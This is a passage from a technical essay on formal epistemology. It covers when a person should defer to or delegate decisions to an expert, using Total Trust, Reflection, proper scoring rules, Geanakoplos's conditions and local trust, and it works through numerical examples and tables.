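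The other half, from accuracy to decisions, requires a wide range of scoring rules. In the counterexample, the expert's estimate of the option is 6.90, 0.30 or 0.60, depending on the world. Under squared error, the principal expects a penalty of about 194 for her own estimate and 139 for the expert's. This is because squared error weights large mistakes heavily, and when the option pays 29, an estimate of 6.90 is much closer than her −0.26. But if she has to choose only between taking the option and declining it for 0, only the estimate's sign matters.

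Dorst and colleagues therefore consider a rule that gives a weight of 1 to prices between −0.1 and 0.1, and a weight of 0.001 to all others. Under this rule, the principal expects a penalty of 1.082 for herself and 1.107 for the expert. She expects to be more accurate about the option, and she is right to make the decision herself.

### Scoring all of an expert's opinions together

The theorem about estimates concerns one quantity at a time. Molinari (2023) proves a similar result in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, using a score that covers all of a person's opinions at once. The philosopher Jason Konek devised this score, which is based on gambles. A gamble has a payoff in each world, and a person finds it acceptable if she expects it to pay at least 0.

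In any given world, she can make two kinds of mistake about a gamble. She may find it acceptable when it actually loses, or unacceptable when it actually pays at least 0. Her inaccuracy in that world is the total size of the payoffs she is mistaken about, under some weighting of all possible gambles. Konek showed that the score is strictly proper if the weighting meets three conditions:

- it is spread out, so that no single gamble has any weight of its own;
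- it gives some weight to every region of the space of gambles, however small;
- it gives the same weight to any set of gambles and to the set of their opposites, in which every gain becomes an equal loss.

Molinari proves that a principal totally trusts an expert if and only if she expects the expert to be at least as accurate as she is by every score of this kind. When she compares the two expected scores, every gamble that she and the expert agree about cancels out. What remains is the gambles she would reject and the expert might accept, and those she would accept and the expert might reject. If X is a gamble she would reject, the effect of letting the expert decide is

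π(E(X) ≥ 0) × Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ 0),

which is never negative under Total Trust. The same reasoning applies to the gambles she would accept.

The converse is harder to prove, because a failure of Total Trust for only one gamble would make no difference to the score. Molinari shows that Total Trust can't fail for only one gamble. If we raise each payoff of the option that pays 29, −3 or −13 by 0.1, the expert still accepts it in every world, and the principal still expects it to lose 0.16. The expert also accepts, and the principal also expects a loss, after any other small increase in the payoffs, even if it is larger in some worlds than in others. Total Trust therefore fails for a region of gambles, and the principal will expect to be more accurate than the expert under a score that gives enough weight to that region and its opposite.

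### Why one rule is not enough

Each of these theorems requires the principal to consider every proper scoring rule. Dorst and colleagues give an example that shows how little she can conclude from a single rule.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in world 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expert's credences in world 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expert's credences in world 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
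| Principal's credences | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In worlds 1 and 2, the expert knows that world 3 is not actual, and the principal doesn't. If the principal learned this, her credence in world 1 would be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, but the expert's is 0.9. In world 3, the expert has the same credences as the principal.

These are the Brier penalties she expects.

| Proposition | Her own penalty | Expert's penalty |
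|---|---|---|
| World 1 is actual | 0.24 | 0.165 |
| World 2 is actual | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| World 3 is actual | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A proposition and its negation have the same Brier penalty, so these three rows cover every proposition that isn't trivially true or false. She expects the expert to do better on two of them and equally well on the third. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking.

Yet Simple Trust fails, because if she learned that the expert's credence in world 1 was at least 0.9, her own would be only 0.8. New Reflection also fails, because an expert with a credence of 0.9 in world 1 would still have that credence if it learned that it was the expert.

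She would also be wrong to hand over every decision. Suppose a ticket costs 0.85 and pays 1 if world 1 is actual. The expert buys it in worlds 1 and 2, so she expects delegating to be worth 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.85 = −0.025, whereas declining the ticket herself would be worth 0. For tickets on world 1, delegating is worthwhile at prices between 0.4 and 0.8 and harmful between 0.8 and 0.9. With the weights of the Brier score, the gains add up to 0.08 and the losses to only 0.005, so the total is positive and doesn't reveal the losses.

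Applying squared error to every estimate, not just to credences, is a more demanding test but still not enough. In another example, the principal's credences in three worlds are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If world 2 or world 3 is actual, the expert knows which. If world 1 is actual, the expert's credences are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. By squared error, the principal expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than hers for every quantity that varies between the worlds.

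But the expert's credence that world 1 is not actual is at least 0.4 in every world, and hers is 0.2. If a ticket costs 0.3 and pays 1 when world 1 is not actual, the expert will always buy it, and she expects to lose 0.1 each time. Her credence violates even van Fraassen's weaker requirement that it fall within the range of credences the expert might have. She expects the expert to do well by squared error because being exactly right in worlds 2 and 3 outweighs a moderate error in world 1.

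Dorst and colleagues suspect that a principal who passes the squared-error test for every quantity must satisfy New Reflection, because they could not find a counterexample. She can pass the test without satisfying Simple Trust, as the ticket at 0.3 shows.

### Is there one correct measure of accuracy?

Some philosophers, including James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, have argued that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, a principal can correctly expect an expert to be more accurate than she is about everything and still be wrong to let it decide everything. Pettigrew supplied the example with squared error.

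One of Pettigrew's arguments uses an axiom called Decomposition, which requires a measure of inaccuracy to depend partly on calibration. People are well calibrated if three-quarters of the propositions to which they give a credence of 0.75 are true, and likewise for every other credence. In the original example, a third of Alice's forecasts give a credence of 0.75 when the correct frequency is 0.7, which adds 1/3 × 0.05², or about 0.0008, to her Brier penalty. The remaining 0.145 arises because her forecasts often leave the weather uncertain, and it would not change if she corrected her credences to match the frequencies.

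In *Accuracy Uncomposed*, Levinstein objects that defining accuracy in terms of calibration gets the order of explanation wrong. Pettigrew belongs to a school that treats accuracy as the only thing that makes beliefs good as beliefs. On this view, any value calibration has should follow from the value of accuracy, so calibration can't be part of the definition of accuracy. Levinstein also thinks the intuitive case for calibration is weaker than Pettigrew supposes. Moreover, calibration is a global property, so whether a credence of 0.75 in rain tomorrow improves someone's calibration depends on whether other, perhaps unrelated, propositions with the same credence are true. Levinstein argues that this conflicts with Pettigrew's own account of what credence functions are.

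In *Accuracy and Calibration*, an article for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Pettigrew and Williams give axioms for strictly proper rules in general. They combine an axiom from Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" with two widely accepted formal assumptions, one of which is that the accuracy of a set of credences is the sum of the accuracy of each.

Dorst and colleagues prefer to count all strictly proper rules for estimates as reasonable, and they suggest three ways to defend this. People might be free to choose a rule according to what they care about, there might be one correct rule but reasonable people could be unsure which, or it might be indeterminate which rule is correct. In each case, someone who defers to an expert should expect the expert to be more accurate under every one of these rules. Dorst and colleagues' main argument is that people naturally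 explain their willingness to let an expert decide by saying they expect the expert to be more accurate, and this explanation works only if all these rules count as reasonable.

A defender of the Brier score could accept all the theorems and still reject this argument. Valuing an expert covers every decision, so it depends on every weighting of bets, but some of those weightings might measure only practical success rather than accuracy. On this view, expecting an expert to be more accurate would no longer be a sufficient reason to let it decide everything. That seems acceptable, because people who say they trust an engineer's accuracy rarely have every possible decision in mind.

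A principal deciding whether to delegate doesn't need to settle whether the Brier score is the true measure of accuracy. Either way, she expects to lose on the ticket at 0.85, so an expert's good Brier score is not enough reason to give it every decision. If she knows which tickets the expert will decide on, and how often, she can use the one scoring rule whose weights match them.

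## What an expert's opinions must be like to deserve trust

Total Trust requires the principal's estimates to follow the expert's, so it can fail because of the principal or the expert. Some experts have credences that no one could totally trust, while others would be good delegates for one principal but bad ones for another. Geanakoplos began to separate these cases in his 1989 work on people who infer too little from what they observe.

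### People who don't notice silence

*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) models people who take signals at face value and often fail to notice when nothing happens. For example, scientists who are surprised by gamma rays may work out that the ozone layer is disintegrating. If there are no gamma rays, they may never think to look for them, and so learn nothing from their absence.

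Suppose the oil in a tank is at a low, medium or high level, and the principal thinks the three levels are equally likely. One alarm sounds unless the level is high, and a second sounds unless it is low. An inspector starts with the same credences as the principal and hears every alarm that sounds, but he never infers anything from an alarm's silence.

| Actual level | Alarms that sound | Credence in low | Credence in medium | Credence in high |
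|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Medium | Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| High | Second | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Suppose the inspector is offered a bet that wins 1.1 if the level is medium and loses 1 otherwise. If the level is low or high, he expects to gain ½ × 1.1 − ½ × 1 = 0.05, so he accepts. If it is medium, he also accepts, because he is sure to win. The principal therefore knows he will accept whatever the level is, and she expects this to be worth (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3. She should keep the decision, even though the inspector knows more than she does, shares her starting point and never rules out the truth.

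Good's theorem doesn't protect her, because it requires exactly one of the possible results to be true. What the inspector learns is "not high", "not low" or both, and these overlap. Geanakoplos worked out which departures from the ideal are harmless. He considered people who all start from the same credences and condition on whatever they notice. They can expect to do at least as well as someone with less information that does divide the possibilities cleanly, in every decision and from any starting credences, if and only if they meet three conditions:

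- they never rule out the actual world;
- if they rule out a world, they would also rule it out in every world they leave open;
- any two sets of worlds they might be left with either have no world in common, or one contains the other.

A principal who decides alone is the simplest case of someone with less information. The inspector breaks only the last condition, since "low or medium" and "medium or high" both include the medium world but neither contains the other. Geanakoplos interprets this condition as remembering a list in a fixed order, so that anyone who remembers an item also remembers everything before it.

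If the inspector listened for the second alarm only after hearing the first, he would meet all three conditions. When the level was high, he would hear nothing, keep a credence of ⅓ in each level and decline the bet. Delegating the bet to him would then be worth (−1 + 1.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. The principal could safely let him decide, even though he would notice less than before.

Geanakoplos's guarantee does not cover a choice between two such people. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, gives an example with three equally likely worlds. The decision maker can accept an option worth 3, 9 or −6, depending on the world, or decline it and get 0.

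| Actual world | Worlds the first expert leaves open | Worlds the second expert leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both experts meet all three conditions, and the first always knows at least as much as the second. But the first takes the option only in world 2, so delegating to that expert is worth 3, while delegating to the second, who takes it in worlds 1 and 2, is worth 4. Deciding alone is worth 2, so the principal gains by delegating to either expert, but gains more from the one who knows less.

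### The averaging condition

Geanakoplos's theorem covers only experts who would agree if they had the same information. Dorst and colleagues found a condition that drops this assumption. Call each set of credences that the principal thinks the expert might have a candidate. A candidate's informed credences are the ones it would have if it learned that it was the expert. The principal totally trusts the expert if and only if

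- each candidate's credences are a weighted average of its own informed credences and the credences of the other candidates it thinks might be the expert;
- the principal's credences are a weighted average of the candidates' credences.

The weights can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and they must be the same for every world. Anyone who can write down the frame can run this test by solving a few equations for the weights and checking their signs. This is far easier than checking every decision, quantity or scoring rule.

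The inspector who ignores silence passes the part of the test that concerns only the expert. When the level is low, his informed credences are (1, 0, 0), because if he learned that his credences were the ones for a low level, he would know the level was low. His actual credences are an even mixture of these and the ones he would have at a medium level:

(½, ½, 0) = ½ × (1, 0, 0) + ½ × (0, 1, 0).

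The reverse is true if the level is high. At a medium level he has no doubts, so his credences and informed credences are the same.

The principal fails because one of the weights she needs is negative. Her credence in a low level is ⅓, and only one candidate gives that level any credence, so that candidate needs a weight of ⅔. The candidate for a high level also needs ⅔, which leaves −⅓ for the third. Someone with credences of 0.2 in low, 0.6 in medium and 0.2 in high would pass, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and could let the same inspector make every decision. But no one who shares the inspector's starting credences and gives all three levels some credence can totally trust him, because whatever he hears makes him more confident that the level is medium.

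The anti-expert fails in a different way, because nobody can totally trust it, whatever their own credences are. In world a, its credence in a is 0.2. To pass the test, that number would have to be an average of its informed credence, which is 1, and the other candidate's credence, which is 0.8, but no average of the two is as low as 0.2. The expert who accepted the option paying 29, −3 or −13 does pass its part of the test, and the fault there was a mismatch with that particular principal.

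### Two experts who are almost the same

An expert can fail by a narrow margin. Dorst and colleagues compare two experts who differ only in world 2.

| Actual world | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ¼, ¼) | (½, ¼, ¼) |
| 2 | (5/16, 8/16, 3/16) | (6/16, 8/16, 2/16) |
| 3 | (¼, ¼, ½) | (¼, ¼, ½) |

In both cases, the candidate for world 2 would become certain of world 2 if it learned that it was the expert. Its actual credences must therefore be an average of (0, 1, 0) and the rows for worlds 1 and 3. Let x be the weight on the row for world 1 and z the weight on the row for world 3. For the first expert, the credences in worlds 1 and 3 come out right if

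x/2 + z/4 = 5/16 and x/4 + z/2 = 3/16.

The solution is x = 7/12 and z = 1/12, which leaves a weight of 1/3 for the informed credences. The other two rows also pass, so a principal who is evenly split between the three worlds can hand this expert every decision.

For the second expert, the right-hand sides become 6/16 and 2/16, so x = 5/6 and z = −1/6. The candidate for world 2 gives some probability to the candidate for world 3 being the expert, yet its own credences put negative weight on that candidate's opinions.

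A bet that wins 5 in world 1, loses 1 in world 2 and loses 10 in world 3 shows the problem. The second expert expects −0.25 from it in world 1 and −4 in world 3, so it declines in both. In world 2 it expects 30/16 − 8/16 − 20/16 = 1/8, so it accepts and loses 1. Anyone who thinks world 2 is possible should therefore refuse to delegate this bet. A principal who had ruled out world 2 could not totally trust the expert either, because total trust would require her credences to be an average of the expert's rows for worlds 1 and 3, and both rows give world 2 a credence of ¼. The first expert declines the bet in all three worlds.

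A bet like this exists whenever a candidate fails the test. If its credences are not an average of the required kind, a hyperplane separates them from its informed credences and from the other candidates, and this hyperplane corresponds to a bet. Only this candidate's credences favor accepting the bet, and they would favor declining it if updated on the fact that this candidate is the expert. Total Trust implies New Reflection, so a principal who learned that the expert had accepted would have to adopt this candidate's informed credences, and would expect to lose. Likewise, if the principal's own credences are not an average of the candidates', some bet is favored by every candidate's credences but not by hers.

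The proof that passing the test is enough resembles the proof that Total Trust implies valuing. It again uses m, the largest amount by which any candidate expects an option to beat delegating. A candidate that expects m would choose that option itself, so its informed version expects no difference between the option and delegating. The candidate's own expectation is an average of this zero and the other candidates' expectations. It can reach m only if the informed version has no weight and the candidate is an average of other candidates that also expect m. Dorst and colleagues rule this out by choosing a candidate that expects m but is not an average of the others that do.

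They also offer an interpretation in which several people reason about a problem and form hunches, then discover that their hunches differ and accept that they may have reasoned badly. A candidate's informed credences are its hunch, since they are what it would think without such doubts. The person who in fact reasoned well may keep their hunch, as some philosophers recommend, adopt an opinion that everyone ends up sharing, as others recommend, or settle anywhere in between. The second expert's mistake is to move outside that range because of its doubts.

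### Reflection and New Reflection as averages

The older principles are conditions of the same kind. If every candidate defers to the expert as a given principle requires, then each candidate's credences must have the form shown in the table. There, "other candidates" means those that candidate thinks might be the expert.

| Principle | What each candidate's credences must be |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Either its own informed credences, or an average of the other candidates' actual credences |
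| Total Trust | Any average of its own informed credences and the other candidates' actual credences |
| New Reflection | An average of its own informed credences and the other candidates' informed credences |

Reflection permits the two extremes and nothing between them. The expert whose credence in a is 0.9 in world a and 0.2 in world b shows why modest candidates can't meet it. By the laws of probability and Reflection, the candidate for world a should average the two figures, weighted by how likely it thinks each is to be the expert's:

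0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

But the candidate's credence is 0.9. Lowering it to 0.83 would not help, because the average would then be 0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.2, or about 0.72. The candidate's credence would have to equal an average of itself and a lower number, which is impossible.

The same thing happens in any finite frame. Some candidates are outermost, meaning that their opinions are not averages of the other candidates' opinions. Under Reflection, an outermost candidate must be certain that it is the expert, because otherwise its opinions would be an average of the others'. It therefore gives no credence to any modest candidate being the expert. All other candidates' opinions are averages of the outermost ones, so they give no credence to this either.

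Total Trust avoids this by giving the candidate something outside itself to balance the others. In the example, 0.9 is 7/8 of the candidate's informed credence of 1 plus 1/8 of the other candidate's 0.2. New Reflection also gives the candidate an informed credence of 1, but it replaces the other candidate's 0.2 with that candidate's informed credence, which is 0. This makes the other candidate's actual opinion irrelevant, which is more than the problem required and is how the anti-expert satisfies New Reflection.

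### Certainty about being certain

Dorst proved that an expert worth trusting must have positive access, which means that whenever the expert is certain of something, it is also certain that it is certain. In symbols, if P(q) = 1, then P(P(q) = 1) = 1.

Another of Geanakoplos's examples shows what goes wrong otherwise. There are three equally likely worlds, a, b and c. The expert learns nothing in a or c, but in b it rules out a and is evenly split between b and c. So in b it is certain that a is not actual, but it considers c possible, and in c it would not be certain of this. The principal lets the expert decide whether to take a bet that loses 2 in a or b and wins 3 in c. In a and c the expert expects to lose ⅓, so it declines. It accepts only in b, where it expects to gain ½ but loses 2. The principal therefore expects to lose ⅔ by delegating.

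The general argument depends on a result in Dorst and colleagues' proofs: if a principal totally trusts an expert, so does each candidate. Suppose a candidate is certain of q but gives some positive probability to the expert's credence in q being at most t, where t is below 1. Total Trust would then require the candidate's credence in q, conditional on that possibility, to be at most t. But conditioning on anything with positive probability leaves a credence of 1 unchanged, so a candidate that is certain of q must also be certain that the expert is.

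Total Trust does not require an expert who is uncertain about something to be certain that he is uncertain. When the level is high, the inspector who listens for the second alarm only after hearing the first is uncertain whether it is high. He thinks it might be low, and if it were, he would be certain that it was not high. So he is not certain that he is uncertain, but the principal can still let him decide.

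Dorst and colleagues suggest using such results to test theories of chance and evidence. If we should defer to the chances, a theory of chance must explain positive access, the condition that anything with a chance of 1 also has a chance of 1 of having that chance. A crude theory that equates the chance of heads with the proportion of heads in four tosses satisfies positive access but fails the averaging condition. Suppose a bet wins 1 if exactly one or three tosses land heads, loses 0.5 if exactly two do, and loses 2 if all four land the same way.

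- If two tosses land heads, the chance of heads is ½, and by the chances the bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.375 × 0.5 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.0625.
- If one or three land heads, the chance is ¼ or ¾, and the bet is worth about −0.28.
- If all four land the same way, the bet is worth −2.

Someone acting on these chances would accept the bet only when exactly two tosses land heads, and would lose every time. No one who thinks that exactly two heads are possible can totally trust these chances, so a Humean who wants people to totally trust chance needs a better theory.

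The difficult cases for evidence are like the clock that reads 12:17. If your evidence made it certain, not just 99% likely, that the time was within a minute of 12:17, it would still leave open that the time was 12:18, and at 12:18 your evidence would leave 12:19 open. Positive access then fails, so you should sometimes prefer not to act on what your evidence supports.

Philosophers disagree about what follows from this result. Weatherson outlines a related argument that evidence must be nested in Geanakoplos's sense, because gathering evidence is valuable and it is valuable only if the evidence is nested. Spencer and Dorst have defended more sophisticated versions, and Williamson and Das have criticised them. One could accept the mathematics and conclude instead that following one's evidence is sometimes a bad policy. A principal choosing a delegate can remain neutral, because an expert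 without positive access will make some decisions badly whether or not it is responding correctly to its evidence.

### Infinitely many worlds

The proofs by Geanakoplos and by Dorst and colleagues cover only frames with a finite number of worlds. The proofs rely at several points on a set of numbers having a largest member, and an infinite set may not have one.

Weatherson shows that Geanakoplos's theorem can fail without this restriction. Suppose the actual world is a number x, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the expert learns only that the number is at least x. For each number z from 0 up to 1, there is an option that pays z if x is above z and loses 1 otherwise.

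If the actual number is 0.6, the expert learns that it is at least 0.6. The probability that it is exactly 0.6 is zero, so the expert expects a payoff of 0.6 from the option for 0.6 and less from every other option. It picks that option and loses 1, because the actual number is not above 0.6. The same happens in every world, though the principal could have guaranteed herself a payoff of 0 by picking the option for 0. Yet the expert meets all three of Geanakoplos's conditions.

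This example needs infinitely many options as well as infinitely many worlds. The definition of valuing covers only finite sets of options, so the example doesn't show that the principal fails to value this expert. Its payoffs also jump from a gain to a loss. Weatherson leaves open whether Geanakoplos's theorem holds when the payoffs change smoothly, or when the infinitely many worlds can be listed one by one. He also argues that the link between trust and value found by Dorst and colleagues does not generalise to all infinite frames, and infinitely many worlds that can be listed are enough for a counterexample to that link.

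A principal can often avoid the problem by rounding. If the expert's instruments have a limited number of readings and the payoffs depend only on rounded values, a finite frame describes her situation and the theorems apply.

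## Trusting an expert on some questions only

A principal who values an expert would hand over every decision, on any subject, and few people deserve that much trust. Most deference is local, meaning that it covers some questions and not others. As Dorst and colleagues point out, you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out your old bananas. You might even defer to political opponents about what their favourite news network says, though not about whether the network is right.

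### Definitions for a single question

We can treat a question as a list of answers, exactly one of which is true. "Will tomorrow be dry, rainy or snowy?" has three answers, and "it won't be dry" is a partial answer to it. A question settles a quantity if the quantity has the same value in any two worlds where the question has the same answer. The question about tomorrow's weather settles the payoff of a bet on snow, but not the price of bananas.

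Each of the main ideas now has a local version.

- The principal reflects the expert on a question if π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q) for every complete or partial answer q.
- She totally trusts the expert on a question if Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t for every number t and every quantity X that the question settles.
- She values the expert on a question if, for every decision problem whose payoffs the question settles, she expects delegating to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself.

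The global version of Total Trust needed only an "at least" condition, because applying it to −X gives the matching "at most" condition for X. This also works for a whole question, since a question that settles X settles −X too. But a principal may trust an expert about a single quantity, such as the number of inches of rain next week. The condition then no longer covers −X, so she has to meet two conditions separately:

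Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t and Eπ(X | E(X) ≤ t) ≤ t.

Suppose her credence in rain is 0.4 and a forecaster's is always 0.1. She meets the first condition, because learning that his credence is at least 0.1 leaves hers at 0.4, but she fails the second, which would require hers to be at most 0.1. She should not let him decide whether to buy a ticket that costs 0.2 and pays 1 if it rains, because she expects to gain 0.2 by buying it and he will always decline. When both conditions hold for a quantity, she expects his estimate of it to be at least as accurate as hers by every strictly proper scoring rule.

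"Local" also has another meaning in this literature. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, calls deference local if the principal adopts the expert's credence in any single proposition when she learns that credence, and global if she adopts all of the expert's credences when she learns them together. Both kinds cover every proposition. Gallow proves that the two differ only for experts like one Gaifman described. In Gaifman's example, three equally likely worlds are arranged in a circle, and the expert always splits its credence evenly between the actual world and the next one. If the principal learns the expert's credence in any single proposition, she should adopt it, but if she learns all of its credences, she can tell which world is actual.

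Gallow considers this difference philosophically negligible, partly because the example stops working if the worlds also differ in how an irrelevant coin landed. Still, the example shows that an expert you match one proposition at a time may not be a safe delegate. If a bet loses 1 in world 1, wins 1.1 in world 2 and loses 3 in world 3, Gaifman's expert accepts it only in world 1, where the bet loses.

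### Trust without Reflection

If an expert is certain of its own credences, valuing it globally is equivalent to satisfying Reflection, but the local versions of these two conditions are not equivalent. Dorst and colleagues show this with an example that has four worlds, which the principal thinks equally likely, and a proposition q that is true in the first two.

| Actual world | Is q true? | Expert's credences in worlds 1 to 4 | Expert's credence in q |
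|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 |
| 3 | No | (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 |
| 4 | No | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

This expert has no self-doubt. In worlds 2 and 3 he can't tell which of the two is actual, but his credences are the same in both, so he knows what his credences are.

- If the principal learns that his credence in q is exactly 0.6, she knows that the actual world is 2 or 3. Her own credence is then 0.5, so she doesn't reflect him.
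- If she learns that it is at least 0.6, she can rule out only world 4, and her credence is 2/3.
- If she learns that it is at most 0.6, she can rule out only world 1, and her credence is 1/3.

Higher and lower thresholds single out world 1 or world 4, where he is certain and correct. She therefore totally trusts him about q.

She can also let him decide about any ticket on q. Suppose a ticket costs 0.55 and pays 1 if q is true. Her credence in q is 0.5, so she would decline it, but he buys it in worlds 1, 2 and 3. She expects to lose 0.025 from his purchases in worlds 2 and 3 and to gain 0.1125 from his purchase in world 1.

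The proof that valuing requires Reflection used a bet that is cancelled unless the expert has one particular set of credences. Here, that bet could be the same ticket, cancelled unless his credence in q is 0.6. He would accept it, and she would expect to lose 0.025. But q doesn't settle this bet's payoff, since q is true in worlds 1 and 2 but the bet is cancelled in one and wins in the other. When a decision's payoffs depend only on q, nobody can limit the decision to the forecast she disagrees with and leave out the ones that make up for it.

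The gap between trusting and reflecting can be much wider than this. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal whose credence in rain is 0.5 and a forecaster whose credence is either 0.6 or 0.4. The principal thinks the forecaster is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if his credence is 0.6 and certainly stay dry if it is 0.4. Suppose the forecaster decides about a ticket that pays 1 if it rains.

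- If it costs less than 0.4, he always buys it, as she would.
- If it costs between 0.4 and 0.6, he buys it exactly when it is going to rain.
- If it costs more than 0.6, he always declines it, as she would.

She never expects to do worse by delegating. At a price of 0.5, delegating is worth 0.25 to her, compared with 0 if she decides alone. But if she learned that his credence was 0.6, she would want to buy a ticket priced at 0.9, and he would decline it. That disagreement is no reason to refuse to delegate, although she could do even better by combining his opinion with her own.

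### Who knows more about Alice?

The same pattern appears with Alice, the weather forecaster in *Local Trust*. When she gives rain a probability of 0.75, it rains only 70% of the time. A reader of the 2025 post asked in the comments whether "you" were meant to seem more of an expert on Alice's calibration than Alice is. According to the reply, this was intended, because Alice is an expert on rain but not necessarily on the quality of her own opinions. The underconfident forecaster was offered in the reply as an easier case, along with a caution that talk of calibration makes the example sound more objective than it is, since all that matters is how you would respond to her credences.

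A commenter also asked what the example has to do with locality, since it seemed that you would defer to Alice on every proposition. According to the reply, her six worlds give 64 propositions, but learning that her credence in rain is above or below some number can teach you only six of them, apart from the trivial one that is always true. Local trust constrains your response only to those six.

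You shouldn't defer to Alice on the proposition that her forecast is 0.75 and it rains. If she knows her own credences, her credence in this proposition is 0.75 when her forecast is 0.75, and 0 otherwise. If you learned that her credence in it was at least 0.75, your own would be only 0.7. Letting her decide about the bet that wins 210 dollars or loses 540 was worth 9 dollars to you. If that bet were cancelled unless her forecast was 0.75, she would still accept it at that forecast, and you would expect to lose 5 dollars by letting her decide.

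### Questions with more than two answers

For yes-or-no questions, Total Trust reduces to Simple Trust. If a quantity is x when q is true and y when q is false, the expert's estimate of it is y + (x − y) × P(q), where P(q) is his credence in q. The estimate rises or falls steadily with that credence, so learning that the estimate is at least t is the same as learning that his credence is at least or at most a certain number.

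Simple Trust about q is also enough for delegating any decision that depends only on q, however many options there are. As the expert's credence rises from 0 to 1, his favourite option changes at certain points. If it changes at a credence of t, the old and new options are equally good at that credence, so switching between them amounts to buying some number of tickets on q at a price of t. The whole decision is therefore a series of ticket purchases, and the principal doesn't expect to lose on any of them. (This assumes that the way he breaks ties depends only on his credence in q.)

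Dorst and colleagues report that a principal who values an expert on a question must totally trust him on that question. In 2021, they conjectured that the converse holds, so that local Total Trust is enough for delegating every decision on a question. They thought this likely because of Levinstein's result about single propositions, but didn't prove it. In 2025, Herrmann and colleagues restated only the global theorem. The proof of that theorem applies Total Trust to the amount by which an option beats delegating. This amount depends on what the expert chooses, so the answer to a question about the weather doesn't determine it.

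The following example shows that the conjecture fails for a question with three answers. It is not from either paper, but it can be checked by hand. A forecaster who is certain of his own credences gives one of five forecasts. The principal has these opinions about them.

| Credences in dry, rain, snow | Probability of this forecast | What she expects to follow |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | Dry |
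| (0, 1, 0) | 0.15 | Rain |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.15 | Snow |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | Rain or snow, equally likely |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | Rain or snow, equally likely |

Suppose one bet wins 10 if it is dry, pays nothing if it rains and loses 18 if it snows. A second bet is the same with rain and snow swapped.

If only the first bet is available, the expert accepts it when he is certain of dry weather and after the forecast of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), when he expects to gain 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 18 = 0.4. The principal expects delegating to be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 9 = 1.2. She expects the same value if only the second bet is available. But if he can take either bet or neither, he takes one of them after each uncertain forecast, and delegating is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 9 = −0.6. His correct forecasts of dry weather earn enough to cover her losses after one of the uncertain forecasts, but not after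 both, so she should keep the decision and decline both bets.

Yet she totally trusts him about the weather. Take any quantity and any threshold t, and let x, y and z be the amounts by which the quantity exceeds t if the weather is dry, rainy or snowy. Total trust requires her expected total of these amounts, over the forecasts whose estimate of the quantity is at least t, to be at least 0. An uncertain forecast contributes 0.1 × (y + z) and a certain one contributes at least 0, so the total can be negative only if y + z is some negative number −k.

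- If only the first uncertain forecast is included, then 0.4x + 0.4y + 0.2z ≥ 0, which means that 2x + y ≥ k. The certain forecasts of dry weather and rain contribute at least 0.3x + 0.15y, which is at least 0.15k. This covers the loss of 0.1k. The same argument works for the second uncertain forecast, with y and z swapped.
- If both are included, then 2x + z ≥ k as well, so x is at least 0.75k. The certain forecast of dry weather contributes at least 0.225k, which covers the loss of 0.2k.

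Ties aside, local Total Trust still protects her in any choice between two options, because the answer to the question determines the difference in value between them. With three or more options and three or more answers, she has to check whether it protects her in the particular decision.

### Calibration as a test of expertise

If the principal expects a forecaster to be calibrated about rain at every level of confidence, she reflects him about rain and can let him decide every bet on it. But a calibrated forecaster may be no use to her. If it rains half the time and he always gives rain a credence of 0.5, letting him decide about a ticket priced at 0.5 is worth nothing. Letting the underconfident forecaster decide is worth 0.25, even though each of his credences is wrong by 0.4.

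Alice's certain forecasts can make up for her overconfident ones because trust depends on what happens after all forecasts of 0.75 or more, whereas calibration depends only on what happens after forecasts of exactly 0.75. They only just make up for them, since you could not trust her if rain followed fewer than 70% of her forecasts of 0.75. The four-world example allows larger departures from calibration. On learning that the expert's credence was 0.6, the principal could have any credence from 0.4 to 0.9 and still trust him.

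An expert's most extreme forecasts have to be good enough on their own. If his highest credence is 0.9 and the claims he assigns it to come true only 85% of the time, he will buy tickets at 0.87 that pay 1 if the claim is true, and lose money on average. A principal checking a track record should therefore worry most about overconfidence at the extremes. Underconfidence there makes an expert less useful, but it doesn't make him a worse decision maker than the principal.

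In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2021) asked 200 people questions such as whether Denver or Phoenix has more inhabitants. Their average confidence was 75%, but on questions like these only 45% of their answers were correct. Dorst argues that such results don't by themselves show irrationality, because rational people can often be expected to be miscalibrated, as a geography class might be if it had learned from an outdated textbook.

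A principal who has to bet on one of the two cities shouldn't let these people choose, because she could be right half the time by tossing a coin. She doesn't need to know whether they are rational. If 60% of their answers had been correct, they would still have been overconfident on average, but more accurate than the coin. She also needs to know how the test questions were chosen. As Dorst points out, people will always look overconfident on questions picked because they tended to get them wrong. She could learn little from their record on such questions about the decisions she wants to delegate.

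## Whether an authority's judgement should replace one's own

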